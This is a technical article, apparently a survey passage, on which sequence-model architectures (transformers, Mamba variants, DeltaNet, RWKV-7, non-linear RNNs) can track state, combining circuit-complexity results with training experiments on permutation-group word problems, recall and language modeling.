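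A model may not need many layers to track state. In *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026) prove that log₂ T + 1 layers with commuting transitions can solve any word problem for words of up to T symbols. The construction is impractical because its state can grow exponentially with T. They also show that extra layers quickly reduce the error on short stretches of input. If ε measures the total change over a stretch and is less than 1, the error with k layers is of order ε to the power 2ᵏ. For ε = 0.5, that is 0.25 with one layer and about 0.004 with three. This may partly explain why deep models do well on inputs of moderate length despite the theorems.

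### One layer for each stage of a group

A layer's state can still depend on token order when its transition matrices commute, because the update also adds a term. Suppose one token changes h to −h and another changes it to 1 − h. Both multiply the state by −1, so their transition matrices commute. But the first token followed by the second gives h + 1, and the reverse order gives h − 1. Modulo 3, these two updates are swaps in S₃. The layer doesn't take remainders, however, so if the two tokens keep alternating, the magnitude of h grows without limit.

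*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves that this always happens when numbers have a fixed number of bits. One diagonal layer can then track a group if and only if the group is commutative. The theorem holds for complex entries and for any function that reads the answer from the state.

The proof concerns a single entry of the state, which each token changes from h to λh + b. If λ has size less than 1, repeating the token pulls the entry towards a fixed value and erases what it held. In a finite group, enough repetitions of any element multiply to the identity, so the correct answer is the same as before the repetitions. The entry therefore cannot have held anything essential to that answer. If λ has size greater than 1, or if λ is 1 and b is not 0, repetition makes the entry overflow, so again it cannot have held anything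 essential.

This leaves only rotations, since multiplying by a complex number of size 1 rotates a point in the plane. The updates −h and 1 − h, for example, are half-turns about 0 and ½. If two tokens rotate an entry about different centres, some combination of them shifts it by a constant, and repeating that combination makes the entry overflow. Each useful entry must therefore rotate about a single centre, and rotations about the same centre commute.

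This argument requires a fixed number of bits. With log precision, two entries starting at 0 and 1 could keep growing with the input, and a read-out that took remainders modulo 3 would give the correct arrangement for S₃ after one layer.

The rotations in a second layer can depend on the first layer's state. For S₃, the two layers keep the same two counts as the transformer construction. The first layer stores its count as a sign, and the second stores its count in thirds of a turn, in a direction set by that sign. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that k layers can track exactly the groups that can be built from commutative groups in k stages. The table applies their theorem to some familiar groups.

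| Group | Sizes of the commutative stages | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counter modulo 60 | 60 | 1 |
| S₃ | 2, 3 | 2 |
| A₄, the even permutations of four objects | 3, 4 | 2 |
| S₄ | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| A₅ and S₅ | none possible | no number is enough |

The proof that fewer layers cannot work starts with the inputs that return the first layer to its starting state. The products of these inputs form a subgroup that the remaining layers must track. Because the first layer's rotations commute, that layer can remove only one commutative stage from the group. A₅ has no such stage, so the whole of A₅ remains to be tracked after every layer.

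This result does not depend on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, and it gives an exact number of layers, which the circuit argument cannot do. But it covers only diagonal models with a fixed number of bits, and it treats their arithmetic as exact except when numbers become too small or too large to represent.

Training may also fail to find a solution that exists. Shakerinava and colleagues trained two-layer diagonal models on sequences of up to 60 elements, and none stayed above 90% accuracy at length 100 on S₃ or A₄. When they started one model close to a hand-built solution for S₃, it learned to handle sequences at least four times longer than those in training. Heo and colleagues had more success with the eight symmetries of a square, another non-commutative group with two stages. A two-layer Mamba variant that allows negative entries got every sequence right at twice the training length.

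The original Mamba cannot use these constructions, because its factors are never negative or complex. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves that models with non-negative factors and a fixed number of bits cannot track even a light switch at every input length. On a long string of 1s, each entry of a layer repeats the same update λh + b with λ at least 0, so it settles instead of alternating, like the rounded running totals in a fixed-precision transformer. Mamba can overwrite a value more easily, since a factor near 0 erases the old value and the added term writes the new one. At this precision, Mamba is therefore well below the TC⁰ bound and fails tasks much simpler than S₅.

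### What does Mamba-3's complex state add?

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds rotations to address this weakness. The model groups the entries of its state into pairs, shrinks both entries of each pair by the same factor, and rotates the pair by an angle that depends on the token. A pair of real numbers can represent one complex number, so this is a diagonal layer with complex entries. A token that flips the light switch can rotate a pair by 180 degrees, and one that adds 1 to a counter modulo 5 can rotate it by 72 degrees.

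In Lahoti and colleagues' tests, where random guessing scores about 0, Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity and 98.5% on modular arithmetic without brackets. Without rotations, it scored 2.3% and 1.5%. The rotation angle has to depend on the token, because otherwise the total rotation depends only on the number of tokens. In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026), a version with fixed angles scored 4.1% on parity and 0.9% on counting modulo 3, while the standard version scored 100% and 95.3%.

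But the rotations all take place in the same fixed planes, so they commute. Turning a pair by 30 degrees and then by 50 gives the same result as 50 and then 30. To compute a product of Mamba-3's transition matrices, a circuit only has to multiply the shrinking factors, add the angles, and find the sine and cosine of each total. TC⁰ circuits can do all of this. Mamba-3's new rule for adding inputs to the state also mixes in the previous token, but this does not affect the transition matrices. Mamba-3 has no equivalent of rotations in three dimensions, which generally do not commute and include the group A₅ of rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself.

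Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge the limit and use "state tracking" mainly for tasks with solvable groups, such as parity. They did not test S₅, but Fujii and Yamakita (2026) tested it in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* by training models on sequences of up to 64 elements and measuring how often the final answer was right.

| Mamba-3 blocks | Counter modulo 5, length 64 | S₅, length 64 | S₅, length 128 |
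|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.93% | 0.78% | 0.91% |
| 2 | 100.00% | 5.53% | 1.11% |
| 4 | 100.00% | 52.86% | 2.28% |

One block is enough for the counter, as the theory predicts for a commutative group. On S₅, one block does no better than guessing among the 120 permutations. Four blocks are right about half the time at the training length but almost never at twice that length, so they have probably learned a method that works only for short sequences. When Fujii and Yamakita added a term that stops the transition matrices from commuting, one block scored 100% on S₅ at length 64 and 99.6% at length 128.

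## What change lets a linear recurrence track state?

Mamba-3 fails on long S₅ words because its transition matrices commute. Fujii and Yamakita removed the failure by adding one term to the matrix, and several earlier designs had made the same kind of change. With this change, the recurrence is still linear, but a step can reverse the sign of part of the state, and the order of the steps can affect the result.

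### A factor of −1

A single number is enough to track a light switch. The state starts at 1, each 1 in the input multiplies it by −1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. For the word 0011, the state after each symbol is 1, 1, −1 and 1, so the switch ends where it started.

In a larger state, the eigenvalues of the transition matrix play the same role as this factor. An eigenvalue is the number by which a matrix multiplies one of its eigenvectors. In 2025 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent model cannot compute parity if its transition matrices have only non-negative eigenvalues. As in Sarrof and colleagues' result on the original Mamba, the reason is that the state cannot keep alternating on a long string of 1s.

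Grazzi and colleagues assume exact multiplication in their proof. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that rounding can produce the missing alternation. For example, the matrix with rows (0.36 0.48) and (0.48 0.64) has eigenvalues 1 and 0. In exact arithmetic, it moves the state (0.12, 0.15) to (0.1152, 0.1536), and further steps change nothing. If the computer rounds each product to two decimal places before adding, the state instead alternates between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16).

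| State before | First entry after | Second entry after |
|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.15) | 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11 | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 |
| (0.11, 0.16) | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |

The state switches between two values, so a layer that applies this matrix at each 1 and does nothing at each 0 can track the light switch. This works only if the computer rounds each product before adding. If it rounded only the total, the state (0.12, 0.15) would never change, and hardware for matrix multiplication usually keeps extra digits until the end of the sum. The construction came after recurrent models with non-negative eigenvalues had unexpectedly learned StateBench's counter tasks in training, but nobody has shown that those models rely on rounding.

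Even in exact arithmetic, requiring non-negative eigenvalues restricts a layer less than it seems to when different tokens use different matrices. The matrix with rows (1 1) and (0 1) and the matrix with rows (1 0) and (−1 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue. Applying the first and then the second gives the matrix with rows (1 1) and (−1 0), and six applications of this product return every state to its starting value. A layer that uses the first matrix for token a and the second for token b therefore cycles on the input ababab….

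### DeltaNet's swap

DeltaNet, which Imanol Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses its state as a memory for pairs of keys and values. Each token supplies a key k, which is a vector of length 1, a value v, and a strength β. The transition matrix is

I − βkkᵀ,

where kkᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is kᵢkⱼ. This matrix multiplies k by 1 − β and leaves every vector perpendicular to k unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 1 − β and 1. With β = 1, it erases whatever the memory holds under the key k, and the added term in the recurrence writes v there instead.

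That is an overwrite, so one layer can implement a flip-flop. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* stacks such layers to solve the word problem of every aperiodic monoid, using a fixed number of bits and no negative eigenvalues. The matrix in the rounding example is also a DeltaNet matrix, with β = 1 and k = (−0.8, 0.6).

The standard version keeps β between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues doubled that range, which allows eigenvalues down to −1. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with k = (1, −1)/√2, which makes each entry of kkᵀ either ½ or −½.

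| | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ ½ | 0 1 |
| Row 2 | ½ ½ | 1 0 |
| Result for the state 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |

With β = 1, the matrix replaces both entries with their average, and no later step can recover the original values. With β = 2, it swaps them. To swap positions i and j of a longer state, k needs 1/√2 in position i, −1/√2 in position j and 0 everywhere else. One layer with five entries can therefore follow any list of swaps among five balls, even though swaps that share a position do not commute.

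In practice the swap is only approximate. The learned β usually approaches the end of its range without reaching it. Gated DeltaNet, the most widely used version, also multiplies the whole state by a decay factor below 1 at each step. If β is 1.98, each swap multiplies the difference between the two entries by −0.98. After 100 swaps of the same pair, about 13% of the difference is left. A trained model can therefore be accurate on short lists and fail on longer ones, even though its design allows an exact solution.

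### Permutations that need several swaps

Most permutations in S₅ are not single swaps. Cycling three objects takes two swaps, and cycling five takes four. The matrix I − 2kkᵀ is a reflection, and using reflections other than swaps doesn't reduce the number needed for a 5 × 5 permutation matrix.

DeltaProduct, from Julien Siems and colleagues (2025), applies several DeltaNet steps for each token, so its transition matrix is a product of several reflections. This takes more computation per token. Four reflections are enough for any permutation in S₅, and two are enough for S₃. Two are also enough for A₅ if the model represents it as the rotations of an icosahedron, because every rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections.

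Extra layers can replace extra steps. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill and colleagues extend a construction by the designers of RWKV-7, another recurrent model. For S₅, the construction cuts the word into blocks of at least four permutations. The product of each block is a single permutation, which can be written as at most four swaps, so the model can apply one swap per position. The lower layers work out the swaps for each block, and the top layer applies them. Four layers are enough, even for products of more general matrices.

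RWKV-7 (Bo Peng and colleagues, 2025) has the transition matrix

diag(w) − λκ(a ⊙ κ)ᵀ,

where diag(w) is a diagonal matrix, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and all the quantities depend on the token. Suppose every entry of w is 1, λ is 2 and κ is (1, −1)/√2. Then a = (1, 1) gives DeltaNet's swap. But a = (0, 1) gives the matrix with rows (1 1) and (0 0), which moves the contents of position 2 into position 1. If the state marks the current situation with a single 1 among zeros, this matrix sends two situations to the same one. No permutation can do that, and neither can a single DeltaNet transition matrix, which is always symmetric.

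PD-SSM (Aleksandar Terzić and colleagues, 2025) can carry out any permutation in one step. Its transition matrix is a product PD, where D is diagonal and each column of P has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The 1 in column j determines where entry j of the state goes. Two entries may go to the same place, so one layer can simulate any machine with finitely many states. Training is difficult because a choice between zeros and ones has no useful gradient. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that PD-SSM uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the output from the discrete choice and the gradient as if the choice were smooth.

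### A class just above NC¹

All these designs can solve the word problem of S₅, but they differ on harder problems. To classify them, Merrill and colleagues use arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract or multiply two integers. A circuit answers "yes" if its final number is positive. PNC¹ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with polynomial size and depth proportional to log n. It contains NC¹, and nobody has proved that it is larger.

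Every linear recurrence of this kind falls inside PNC¹. A tree of pairwise products multiplies the transition matrices in log n rounds, and each product of two fixed-size matrices takes a constant number of arithmetic gates. The numbers can grow to polynomially many bits, so simulating one arithmetic gate may require many Boolean gates.

DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are as powerful as this bound permits, since four layers of either can solve a PNC¹-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether the top left entry of the product of a list of 3 × 3 matrices is positive, where every matrix entry is −1, 0 or 1. Both models have a diagonal-plus-low-rank transition matrix, which is a diagonal matrix minus a matrix built from two vectors.

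PD-SSM stays inside NC¹ because its matrix products have a simple structure. Each entry of a product of n general 3 × 3 matrices is a sum over 3ⁿ⁻¹ paths, where each path's term is the product of one entry from each matrix. In a product of PD matrices, at most one path from each starting position has a non-zero term. A circuit can find that path by composing functions on a small set of positions, which is a word problem for a finite monoid, and then multiply the entries along it.

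The difference between PNC¹ and NC¹ doesn't matter for state tracking in the strict sense, because there are only finitely many states and both kinds of model can track them. The PNC¹ result also requires numbers whose length grows with the input. With a fixed number of bits, a recurrent model run step by step is a finite-state machine, so it cannot go beyond NC¹. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues reaches this limit, since it can solve the word problem of every finite monoid at fixed precision, although the known proof adds a fixed string of tokens before the input.

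### What does a non-linear recurrence add?

A non-linear recurrence can compare its state with the input and update the state based on the result. Merrill and colleagues use this to determine whether a graph contains a path from one given node to another. Every node in the graph has at most one outgoing edge, and the input lists the edges in order of their starting nodes.

Suppose the start is node 2, the target is node 7, and the edges are 1→4, 2→3, 3→6, 4→5 and 6→7. The network stores the number of its current node. It ignores 1→4, moves to 3 and then to 6, ignores 4→5, and moves to 7. Storing a node number takes O(log n) bits, and one layer is enough.

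A linear layer could do this with a separate entry for each node, but its state would then have to grow with the graph. The problem is complete for L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n. If some problems in L need circuits even slightly deeper than those for PNC¹, no linear recurrent model with a fixed state size can solve the graph problem for all graphs.

With polynomially many bits, one layer of a non-linear recurrent network can solve problems complete for P (polynomial time). The network can store a stack of bits as the binary digits of one number. Halving the number makes room for a new digit at the top, and doubling it removes the top digit. The network can read the top digit and choose its next action accordingly, which lets it simulate an ordinary computer.

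This power makes such networks harder to run in parallel. The table gives the depth of the best known circuits of two-input gates for inputs of 65,536 and 1,048,576 tokens, omitting constant factors. Here, log* n is the number of times the logarithm must be applied, starting from n, before the result is at most 1.

| Model | Depth | 65,536 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, Mamba, PD-SSM | log n | 16 | 20 |
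| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | log n · log* n | 48 | 60 |
| Non-linear network, log precision | log² n | 256 | 400 |
| Non-linear network, one step at a time | n | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |

The second row uses Merrill and colleagues' value of 3 for log* n. With base-2 logarithms it would be 4 or 5, giving depths of 64 and 100, still far below the third row. Nobody knows a circuit family for an L-complete problem whose depth grows more slowly than log² n. For non-linear networks with polynomial precision, even a depth of log¹⁰⁰ n would be too small unless every problem in P has highly parallel circuits, and few complexity theorists believe that.

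The third row is also more theoretical than it looks. A general way to reach depth log² n is to work out, for every possible state, where one step leads, then two steps, then four, and so on. With log precision there are polynomially many states, but their number can still be enormous. Practical methods instead guess all the hidden states at once and correct the guesses repeatedly, solving a linear recurrence each time. These methods take about log² n time on predictable systems. According to Mishra and colleagues, they also use a lot of memory, and nobody can tell in advance how many rounds of correction a given network will need.

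### Training on these problems

Merrill and colleagues trained a non-linear network, DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and a transformer on the graph problem and on products of 3 × 3 matrices. They used examples of sizes 1 to 100 for training and sizes up to 300 for testing.

Every model did well on graphs of the sizes used in training, but only the non-linear network stayed near-perfect on larger ones, as the theory predicts. However, the theorems concern arbitrarily long inputs, and a linear model with a large enough state could handle 300 nodes. The experiment therefore shows that the linear models did not learn a method that works on larger graphs, but it does not show that they were unable to represent one.

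The matrix task had two versions. In one, the arithmetic is modulo a fixed number m, so there are finitely many matrices and the task is a standard word problem. It is NC¹-complete, since the invertible 3 × 3 matrices modulo 2 alone form a simple non-commutative group with 168 members. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the non-linear network were near-perfect at the training lengths and moderately less accurate on longer lists. Mamba and the transformer did badly at every length.

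In the other version the entries are ordinary whole numbers, and the same three models stayed perfect or nearly perfect up to 300 matrices. This is weaker evidence for the PNC¹ theorem than it seems, because the entries can grow exponentially with the number of matrices, and an ordinary floating-point number cannot then store them exactly. The models probably tracked the leading digits, which would usually be enough.

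*Olmo Hybrid* tests swaps with short programs that exchange the values of five variables. The model has to predict the final value of one variable, so guessing is right 20% of the time. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues stayed near-perfect at every length tested, up to 128 updates, while a transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet scored 21.5% at 64 updates and 22.3% at 128, barely better than guessing. Merrill and colleagues also included checks of the intermediate values in the training programs, which gave the models more help than the final answer alone would.

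Mishra and colleagues got a less encouraging result on S₃. They trained models on words of length 128 and tested them on words of length up to 512.

| Model | Result on S₃ |
|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | did not learn the task |
| Gated DeltaProduct, two reflections per token | near-perfect to length 256, worse beyond |
| GRU, a non-linear network from 2014 | at least 99.5% to length 512 |
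| M²RNN, a new non-linear network | at least 99.5% to length 512 |

Gated DeltaNet fails on three objects despite succeeding on five. The three-object task, the S₃ word problem, includes the two permutations that move all three objects, and each of these takes two swaps. A model that makes one swap per token would have to divide the work between layers, which is harder to learn. Gated DeltaProduct has enough reflections in every step but still loses accuracy on long words, so expressive power alone doesn't explain the gap. Gated DeltaNet's failure here came from training. Its matrix is not diagonal, although Mishra and colleagues group it with the diagonal models in TC⁰.

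### Does state tracking improve language models?

Olmo Hybrid is a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. It has the same design as the institute's transformer Olmo 3, except that Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues replace three of every four attention layers. Merrill and colleagues trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens, with settings close to those of Olmo 3. It matched Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. From smaller runs, they project that a transformer needs 1.3 times as much data as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion.

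They explain the saving by modeling text as many separate tasks, some of which a given architecture cannot express. A more expressive architecture can learn more of these tasks exactly, so it learns more from each token. But one of their experiments fits this explanation poorly. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with and without the features that matter for state tracking and measured the average prediction error in bits per byte.

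| Model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 layers | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, non-negative eigenvalues | 0.667 |

Gated DeltaNet layers helped, but enabling them to perform a swap made almost no difference on ordinary text at this scale, although the same change had fixed the model's failure on five-variable programs. The differences were small and inconsistent at other sizes too. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their theory, but add that nobody has ruled out that Gated DeltaNet can solve some NC¹-complete problem without negative eigenvalues. Several large hybrids, including Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, keep the narrower range for β.

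The advantage also didn't carry over to every kind of reasoning. After fine-tuning with the same general recipe, Olmo Hybrid still did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge tests but scored 10.2% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against Olmo 3's 20.4%. The recurrent layers were sensitive to small numerical differences. A software optimisation that had little effect on the transformer sharply lowered the hybrid's scores, and storing the recurrent state with 32 bits per number brought them back to about their previous level.

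M²RNN gives up linearity altogether. Its state is a matrix H, and at each token it computes

Z = tanh(HW + kvᵀ),

where tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1 and W is the same at every step. The new state is fH + (1 − f)Z, where f is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Older non-linear networks trail far behind transformers as language models, and Mishra and colleagues argue that the main reason is their small state. They tested this on models with about 410 million parameters, measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

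| State | Numbers per layer | Perplexity without f | Perplexity with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 1,360 | 33.45 | 26.95 |
| Matrix | 86,016 | 26.41 | 22.97 |

They then trained models with 7 billion parameters, about 1.1 billion active for each token, on 100 billion tokens. A hybrid of M²RNN and attention reached a perplexity of 13.00, against 13.51 for one with Gated DeltaNet and 14.94 for a transformer. However, a Mamba-2 hybrid reached 13.10, beating the Gated DeltaNet hybrid even though Mamba-2 has diagonal transition matrices and belongs to TC⁰. In Olmo Hybrid's experiments, Gated DeltaNet had beaten Mamba-2. Results on ordinary text evidently do not follow the order of the complexity classes.

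A non-linear layer has to process tokens one at a time, but a model may not need many such layers. Replacing a single Gated DeltaNet layer with an M²RNN layer lowered the hybrid's perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and slowed training by at most 6% at 16,000 tokens.

### What a bounded state forgets

A recurrent model has to keep everything it may need later in a state of fixed size. Suppose it reads a list of m bits and then has to report the bit at a given position. If the state has fewer than m bits, two different lists must leave the model in the same state, and it will give the wrong answer for one of them at any position where they differ. A transformer avoids this by storing a key and a value for every token. For an input of about 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in the Olmo 3 configuration stores 512 mebibytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 mebibyte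 whatever the input length.

Trained models lose information long before they reach the theoretical limit. In Merrill and colleagues' recall test, Gated DeltaNet returned the right bit 83.2% of the time from a list of 64 bits and 67.6% of the time from a list of 128, where guessing gives 50%. A few dozen floating-point numbers can hold 128 bits, so the model had not learned to store the list reliably. Transformers and hybrids had perfect or nearly perfect scores. Negative eigenvalues hardly changed the scores.

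The size of the state also matters on real documents. Mishra and colleagues averaged the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter models over six tests of finding information in a text.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain non-linear network | 19.4% |
| GRU | 25.2% |
| M²RNN | 37.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 41.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 42.2% |
| Transformer | 45.5% |
| Hybrid of M²RNN and attention | 55.6% |

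M²RNN tracks S₃ better than Gated DeltaNet, but its state is one-third the size and it is worse at retrieval. Adding attention more than makes up for its weaker retrieval.

Some tasks need both state tracking and recall. In one from *Olmo Hybrid*, five variables each hold a position in a long list of bits. After many swaps of the variables' values, the model must output the bit at the position the first variable now holds. Recurrent layers can follow the swaps, and an attention layer can then look up the bit. A transformer cannot follow the swaps at every length if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, and a recurrent model with a bounded state cannot do the lookup. In training, only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed essentially perfect up to 128 swaps and 128 bits. The hybrid without them fell to 57.0%.

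Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in NC¹ if enough blank tokens are added to the input. The attention layers carry out Barrington's translation of the problem into a list of permutations, and the Gated DeltaNet layers multiply them.

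## Do trained models fail where the theorems predict?

A trained model can get a long list of swaps wrong for three reasons. Its architecture may be unable to express the task, so that no weights would give the right answer at every length. Suitable weights may exist but training may not find them, so the model fails even at the lengths it trained on. Or the model may learn a method that works at those lengths but not on longer inputs.

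The circuit theorems concern only the first reason, and no experiment can observe it directly, because every test uses inputs of bounded length. Experiments can check whether models fail on tasks outside TC⁰ while succeeding on similar tasks inside it. Recurrent networks with rich transition matrices mostly behave as the theory suggests. Transformers have trouble with both kinds of task.

### Three groups of the same size

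Merrill and colleagues made an early controlled comparison in 2024, alongside their proof that S4 and Mamba are in TC⁰. They used three groups with 60 elements each, so a random guess had the same chance of being right in all three.

| Group | Elements | Commutative | Solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₆₀ | numbers modulo 60 | yes | yes |
| A₄ × Z₅ | an even permutation of four objects, paired with a number modulo 5 | no | yes |
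| A₅ | even permutations of five objects | no | no |

If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, only the word problem of A₅ lies outside TC⁰.

Each element was one token, and the models had to output the running product after every element, which gives far more guidance in training than the final answer alone. The training data included all 3,600 pairs of elements and so covered the whole multiplication table. Merrill and colleagues compared transformers, S4, Mamba, a simple RNN, and a variant of S4 whose entire transition matrix depends on the token. For each sequence length, they recorded the fewest layers each model needed to get more than 90% of test sequences right.

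The RNN and the modified S4 needed one layer for every group and every length tested. On A₅, the transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, and the transformer needed at least as many as the other two, often more. Models that cannot express the task at fixed depth should show this pattern. But the required depth also grew on A₄ × Z₅, which is solvable. Merrill and colleagues suggested that either these models cannot express everything in TC⁰, or they can express A₄ × Z₅ at constant depth but training has difficulty finding the solution.

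Later theorems suggest a different explanation for each architecture. With a fixed number of bits, Mamba's non-negative factors prevent it from counting modulo 5 on inputs of arbitrary length, so it cannot express A₄ × Z₅. Transformers with averaging hard attention and log precision can express every solvable group, so their failures more likely come from difficulty in learning, although the question remains open for softmax attention. Mamba also cannot express Z₆₀ on inputs of arbitrary length, but Merrill and colleagues report that the required depth grows only for the two non-commutative groups, probably because their sequences were too short for that limit to matter.

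Whatever made A₄ × Z₅ hard for transformers could also have made A₅ hard, which weakens the growth on A₅ as evidence for the circuit bound. The models were also trained and tested at the same lengths, so the comparison doesn't measure length generalisation.

### Accurate at length 100, wrong elsewhere

Transformers can learn even A₅ and S₅ when the length is fixed. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-like models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 finite-state machines, using random input sequences of length 100 and labels that gave the state after every step. For every machine, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. Machines with non-commutative groups needed more layers, and training was erratic, with accuracy sometimes falling during training. These results are consistent with the theorems, because a tree that combines elements in pairs needs only seven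 rounds for 100 elements.

The same models made errors when the test data differed from the training data. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained them on strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, then varied that probability in testing. Accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from a half, and the errors came on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. About 99.8% of random 100-bit strings have between 35 and 65 1s, and a million such strings will almost certainly not include one with 80. A model that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the total is even would therefore get no training on a total of 80. An LSTM, a non-linear recurrent network, needs to store only whether the count so far is even or odd, and it made no errors.

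Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, partly because the models had not been trained on the encodings of later positions. Shifting the positions at random during training, so that all of them were covered, reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Leaving out positional encodings had a similar effect. Both results are failures to generalise, which the circuit bound does not explain because parity is in TC⁰.

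Liu and colleagues trained models on S₅ again, but gave them state labels at only some positions. As the labels became sparser, transformers stopped finding good solutions, while the LSTM was unaffected. Because the task and the lengths were the same as before, the transformers could express a solution but did not learn it.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned to add numbers modulo m. They tested only on lengths that the training data covered. The table gives their results for parity when the model is shown only the final answer.

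| Longest string | 5 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| State-space model with full transition matrices, 1 layer | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |

The transformer had to be trained on about a quarter of the 2,044 strings of 2 to 10 bits, and the LSTM on about 1%. Labelling every position helped the transformer, which then learned parity up to length 30 from 11,700 examples, while the LSTM needed two examples.

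Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared one model trained on all lengths with separate models trained on one length each. If Nₙ is the number of examples needed for length n alone, and N is the number needed for all lengths up to L together, they define the sharing factor as

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N.

A model that learned one step and reused it would need little extra data for each new length, so its κ would be well above 1. For addition modulo 5, both recurrent networks had κ well above 1 when trained with final answers or with a label at every position. The transformer's κ was about 1 or lower in every format. When it had to write out the partial sums after reading the input, κ was 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed more than three times as much data as the separate models combined. Training on one length evidently taught the transformer almost nothing about the next, which would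 also explain why it fails on unseen lengths. In these experiments, high κ and good length generalisation occurred together.

### Learning from a Python session

Language models learn by predicting the next token of ordinary text, which doesn't label the state at every step. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the S₅ word problem into such text. Its data consists of interactive Python sessions in which commands such as `a, b = b, a` rearrange five variables, and an occasional `print` reveals part of the current state. To predict what a `print` will show, the model has to follow the rearrangements since the start or combine them with what earlier `print` commands revealed.

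They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained transformer with 0.6 billion parameters, on sessions of 64 commands. When the commands were swaps, the model's accuracy fell as the `print` commands became rarer, from one after every command to one after every fourth. When the commands were arbitrary permutations, the model did not learn the task.

Siems and colleagues then trained three models of about 280 million parameters from scratch on arbitrary permutations. The training sessions grew in four stages, from 8 commands with a `print` after each to 64 commands with a `print` after every eighth. The test used 128 commands with a `print` after every sixteenth. DeltaNet with eigenvalues down to −1 tracked the state reliably in all five runs, but DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues and the transformer did not. Composing 64 permutations in pairs takes only six rounds, so the transformer's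 failure is one of learning rather than expressive power.

In the trained DeltaNet, only one head, in layer 12, consistently set the strength β to 2, the value a swap needs. When Siems and colleagues scaled that head's β back to the range from 0 to 1, accuracy dropped significantly. Doing the same to any other head in the layer changed nothing. The network had therefore learned the mechanism that the theory describes. It may have helped that a Python command for rearranging five variables takes many tokens, which leaves room for several reflections, whereas every permutation was a single token in the S₃ test that Gated DeltaNet failed.

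Real programs are harder to follow because some of their steps are hidden. For example, a program may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5, so the model must track probabilities. Suppose elements 1, 2 and 3 start in positions 1, 2 and 3. The program repeatedly makes such a random swap of positions 2 and 3 and then prints position 2, which holds element 2 every time. Element 3 must therefore be in position 3 each time. A linear layer that stores the probability of each element being in each position can set the printed entry back to 1, but it cannot rescale the other probabilities.

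| Rounds completed | True probability that element 3 is in position 3 | Value stored by the linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 |

In the common 16-bit format, the stored value is the smallest positive number it can represent after 24 rounds and 0 after 25. A non-linear recurrence can rescale after every `print`. This argument about what linear layers can express covers only two natural ways of storing the probabilities. With a fixed number of bits, there are finitely many sets of stored values, so a linear layer could in principle track each set as a separate state. Siems and colleagues estimate that ten elements, with ten possible levels for each probability, would require 10⁸¹ states.

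### StateBench

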